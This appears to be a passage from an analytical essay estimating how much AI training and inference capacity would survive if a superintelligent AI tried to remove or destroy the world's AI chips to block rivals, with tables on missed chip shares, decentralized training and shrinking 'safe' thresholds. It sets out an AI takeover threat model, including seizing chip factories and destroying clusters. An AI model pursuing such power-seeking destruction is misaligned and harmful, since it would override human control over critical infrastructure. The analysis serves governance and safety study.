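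An AI with millions of robots and several years could probably do that as well. But a rival would probably threaten the AI most before it had those robots, because it would not yet have the factories and power plants that would put it far ahead of a newcomer. During that time, chipmakers would also be adding millions of H100e a month, unless the AI had already taken control of their factories or shut them down.

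## What the surviving chips could train

Every plan for removing the world's AI chips would leave some behind. Even one percent of the current stock is 470,000 H100e. How much the remaining chips matter depends on what their owners could train and whether they could use the chips together.

### From chips to training runs

The earlier formula for how long a training run takes can be turned around to give the run's total operations, or FLOP:

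total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

The estimates here assume that each H100e has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and does useful work at 40 percent of that speed. They use the H100's approximate 16-bit peak, which is about half its 8-bit peak, because many training runs still do much of their arithmetic with 16-bit numbers.

Take an illustrative stock of 30 million H100e, a little less than the world had in mid-2026. One percent of it is 300,000 H100e, about three times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used at the end of 2023. A tenth of a percent is 30,000 H100e, which in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) could perform:

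30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 9 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The missed 0.1% of chips could do more than four times that much computation in three months.

The table repeats the calculation for the estimated stock of 47 million H100e in early December 2026. It also includes Grok 4, xAI's model from July 2025. Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was the largest known in a summary by Epoch AI.

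| Share missed | H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match GPT-4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 470,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 30 hours | 1 month |
| 0.1% | 47,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 12 days | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 4,700 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4 months | 8 years |
| 0.001% | 470 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3 years | 85 years |
| Two servers | 16 | 5 × 10^22 | 100 years | 2,500 years |

Two servers with sixteen H100s between them could do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so by that rule it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat more than the two servers could do in a year.

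The newest models were probably trained with far more computation than Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and one percent of the chip stock would need about ten months to match one of them.

A recent run suggests that 40 percent utilization is optimistic. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that the run uses 11 racks of 72 Blackwells and will take about three months and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Those 792 chips are equivalent to about 2,000 H100e, and the formula predicts that they would perform 6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. Marin gets less than half of that, probably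 in part because its model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token but requires the chips to exchange a lot of data.

Still, 2,000 H100e is only about 1/23,000 of the world's stock. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the computing time was a gift from the Huang family's foundation. Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the project has a staff of ten. An academic team with a donor can now train a model with more parameters than GPT-3 on a few racks of chips.

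Developing a new model takes more computation than its final training run. Most of the computing capacity that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI. Someone copying Marin could skip many of these experiments, because the project publishes its code, data and failures. A group trying to build the first or second superintelligence would have no such recipe to follow, so it would probably need much more computation than its final run uses.

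### Why scattered chips are worth less

The table treats the surviving chips as one cluster. In ordinary training, each group of chips works through its own batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups must combine their results before any of them can start the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this happens several times a second.

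Epoch AI calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home internet connections. At an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging one full set of parameter changes would take about eight days. Training the model took roughly 235,000 of these exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

Memory is the other obstacle. At the 16 bytes per parameter used earlier, training DeepSeek-V3 takes at least 134 H100s just to hold the model and its working data. An owner with one server couldn't train it, even slowly, without splitting the model across other people's machines.

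Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each group train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. In tests, the groups went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Other methods round off the changes so that each takes fewer bits, or send only the largest changes at first and the rest later.

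These savings have a price, which rises with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight costs as much quality as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the extra computation needed for n groups is:

extra computation = 1.5^(log n ÷ log 8)

For 10,000 groups this comes to a factor of six, which is Epoch AI's estimate. The measurements cover at most a handful of groups, so the extrapolation becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows.

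### What internet training has achieved

The largest of these runs to finish trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. At least 70 participants joined and left during the run, with up to 20 contributing at once (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each needed at least one server with eight B200s, which is about 20 H100e.

The participants sent only one value in every 64, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position. Sending everything would have taken 32 bits for each of the 64 values, so the compression was:

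64 × 32 ÷ (2 + 12) ≈ 146

They also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, so in total they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Not given |
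| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 63% of a centralized run's |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent. Covenant-72B's result is respectable for its training method, though LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. But model size and training FLOP don't guarantee good performance. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 percent on the same exam, slightly below the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

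The 94.5 percent comes from 20 minutes of computing followed by a 70-second pause, which seems too short for the connection speeds in the paper. With 20 participants, each would have to download nearly 40 gigabytes per round, which takes about ten minutes at the stated 500 megabits per second. At that speed, the chips would have been computing only about two thirds of the time. The participants may have had much faster links, as data centers usually do.

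A chip can also be busy without being efficient. Judging by the amount of text in each round, Covenant's B200s did about 2 × 10^14 useful operations per second per H100e, which is half the rate assumed for the table of missed chips and close to Marin's rate.

Training runs on gaming cards have been much smaller. *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. Pluralis split the model among the machines, so no machine had to hold all of it. The network processed 170,000 tokens per second, about as much as 22 H100s would at 40 percent utilization. At that rate, it would have needed about 85 years to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

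Data centers that share a few fast links get better results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary account, reports that a newer version of DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched ordinary training on standard tests.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which introduced the method, reports that a model with 5 billion parameters matched the quality of standard training with about a hundredth of the usual network traffic. It also reports that training continued well despite frequent chip failures. Nobody has published a similar result for a model near the frontier.

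### Pooling chips that belong to strangers

Suppose a search misses 0.01 percent of the stock, or 4,700 H100e, in 235 servers like Covenant's. At Covenant's speed, the chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The formula for extra computation gives a factor of 2.9 for 235 groups, so this would equal about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training. Marin gets the same from 2,000 H100e in 11 racks, so scattering the chips would waste a little over half of their useful computation.

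If the search missed one percent of the chips, held in 23,500 such servers, the same method gives about 10^26 FLOP, or five times GPT-4's training compute. But that would require every owner to join a network more than a thousand times the size of Covenant's.

Getting owners to take part may be harder than connecting their machines. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't be the limit for some time and that the main uncertainty is how much hardware a volunteer network could attract. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins for medical research. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The computers that run Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

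Both networks recruited in public, one by appealing to a good cause and the other by offering money. Covenant also paid its participants, through a blockchain anyone could inspect. After a worldwide removal of chips, an open invitation to contribute chips would also reach whoever was looking for those chips. A secret network could admit only people who trusted each other, so it would presumably be much smaller.

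### Running a model takes far less

Anyone with a copy of a trained model and enough memory can run it. Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Nvidia. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive or in the memory of one server with eight B300s.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the most capable downloadable models have trailed the leading closed ones by about four months. If a search missed 0.1% of the stock, the owners could have more than 2,000 servers running such a model, each answering many requests at once without needing to exchange data with the others.

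H100e also understates how useful the newest chips are for running models. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as fast as its computing capacity. A thousand H100e of new Blackwells could therefore be much more useful for this than a thousand old H100s.

Adapting an existing model also takes little compute. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens, a little over one percent of the number used in the original training. By the six-operations rule, this took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do it in 12 days at 40 percent utilization, and they would have just enough memory.

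Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, suits scattered chips better than the first stage of training does. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program scores them. Different machines can make these attempts separately, even with slightly outdated copies of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Making the attempts took four times as much computing power as updating the model.

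An AI that feared a rival would have to worry about people improving the best model they still had, which could take much less computation than training a new one from scratch. The AI could try to delete every copy of that model, but finding all the hard drives would be even harder than finding all the chips.

The survivors might not need many experts. 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that one researcher at Mirendil, a Silicon Valley start-up, developed a coding model with between 100 and 500 billion parameters in three and a half months. AI agents wrote more than 99 percent of the code. The model came close to Kimi K3 on some of the company's own tests. The stated cost of under $10 million covers the agents, the data and the experiments. The article doubts that this lowers the barrier by much. The agents also need chips of their own, which would have to come from the same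 small supply.

### A safe remainder shrinks over time

The clearest evidence of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability comes from running models rather than training them. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures can't be applied directly to training, because the range is so wide and because prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition.

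Hall reports that Marin's switch to a mixture of experts should have made training 6.7 times as efficient as the project's earlier recipe, but the actual gain was 3.6 times on the older type of TPU it was using. One project's improvement on its own earlier method is weak evidence about the whole field, but it shows how much a single design change can improve training efficiency.

The next table starts from the assumption that surviving chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would be just too few to build a rival. It shows how far this safe level would fall if the computation needed dropped two-, three- or fivefold each year. These rates are illustrative, and the true rate could lie outside this range.

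| Yearly improvement | Safe level after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 50,000 H100e | 12,500 | 3,100 |
| 3-fold | 33,000 H100e | 3,700 | 410 |
| 5-fold | 20,000 H100e | 800 | 32 |

At any of these rates, the safe level falls much faster than chips wear out. A search that was thorough enough when it ended could become inadequate within a few years, even if no one makes new chips.

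But removing the chips would probably slow this progress. Researchers test new methods by training models, and leading laboratories use most of their research capacity for such experiments. With a thousandth of the hardware, they could test far fewer ideas at large scale. They would keep everything they had already learned, and people or surviving AI models could still devise new methods on paper and test them in small experiments. The safe level would therefore keep falling, but perhaps much more slowly than it does today.

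### Would removing the big clusters be enough?

Many proposals for governing AI rely on the idea that frontier models need huge, visible data centers. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), this idea is attractive because such sites are easy to detect and belong to only a few companies. If the idea is right, governing frontier AI doesn't require finding every server, down to those in universities.

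The largest training runs over the internet have used about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4. The computation used in such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can keep growing that fast for that long, and expects them to stay behind for the rest of the decade.

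Companies with a choice also prefer large sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but will probably build bigger single sites first. Each of the dozen sites would still have to be large, and investigators could find them with current methods.

Pluralis, which builds software for training models over the internet, disagrees. Its *Decentralized Training Looms* accepts that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those in a data center, but argues that no basic technical barrier prevents this kind of training. Pluralis has an obvious interest in this being true. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, largely agrees with Pluralis about the technology but not about how much hardware such projects can gather.

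These forecasts are about keeping up with the frontier, though, and after a worldwide removal there would be no frontier to keep up with. What would matter is whether the remainder could reach some fixed level. For that purpose, the largest cluster left intact may matter more than any pool of strangers:

| Largest cluster left | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 3 × 10^26 | 6 days |
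| 10,000 H100e | 3 × 10^25 | 2 months |
| 1,000 H100e | 3 × 10^24 | 19 months |

An attacker who destroyed only the 99 tracked sites could easily leave clusters of the first kind, and one of them could match Grok 4 in five months. Public supercomputers also provide capacity outside the hyperscalers' sites. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe, which people had previously considered unfeasible. To stop the survivors from repeating GPT-4 within a year, an attacker would have to destroy every cluster of about 1,000 H100e or more, and that threshold would fall as methods improved.

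GPT-4 was not dangerous in the way that matters here, so whether the surviving chips could train another GPT-4 may be the wrong test. Suppose a superintelligence took 10^29 FLOP to train, about 20 times the likely size of today's largest runs. With all the chips working together perfectly in a single cluster, one percent of the stock would need 17 years, and a tenth of a percent would need 170. If better methods brought the requirement down to 10^26 FLOP, the same tenth of a percent could do it in two months. People who call a small remainder harmless and people who want to find every server mostly disagree about how much compute a superintelligence would take, which no experiment has measured so far.
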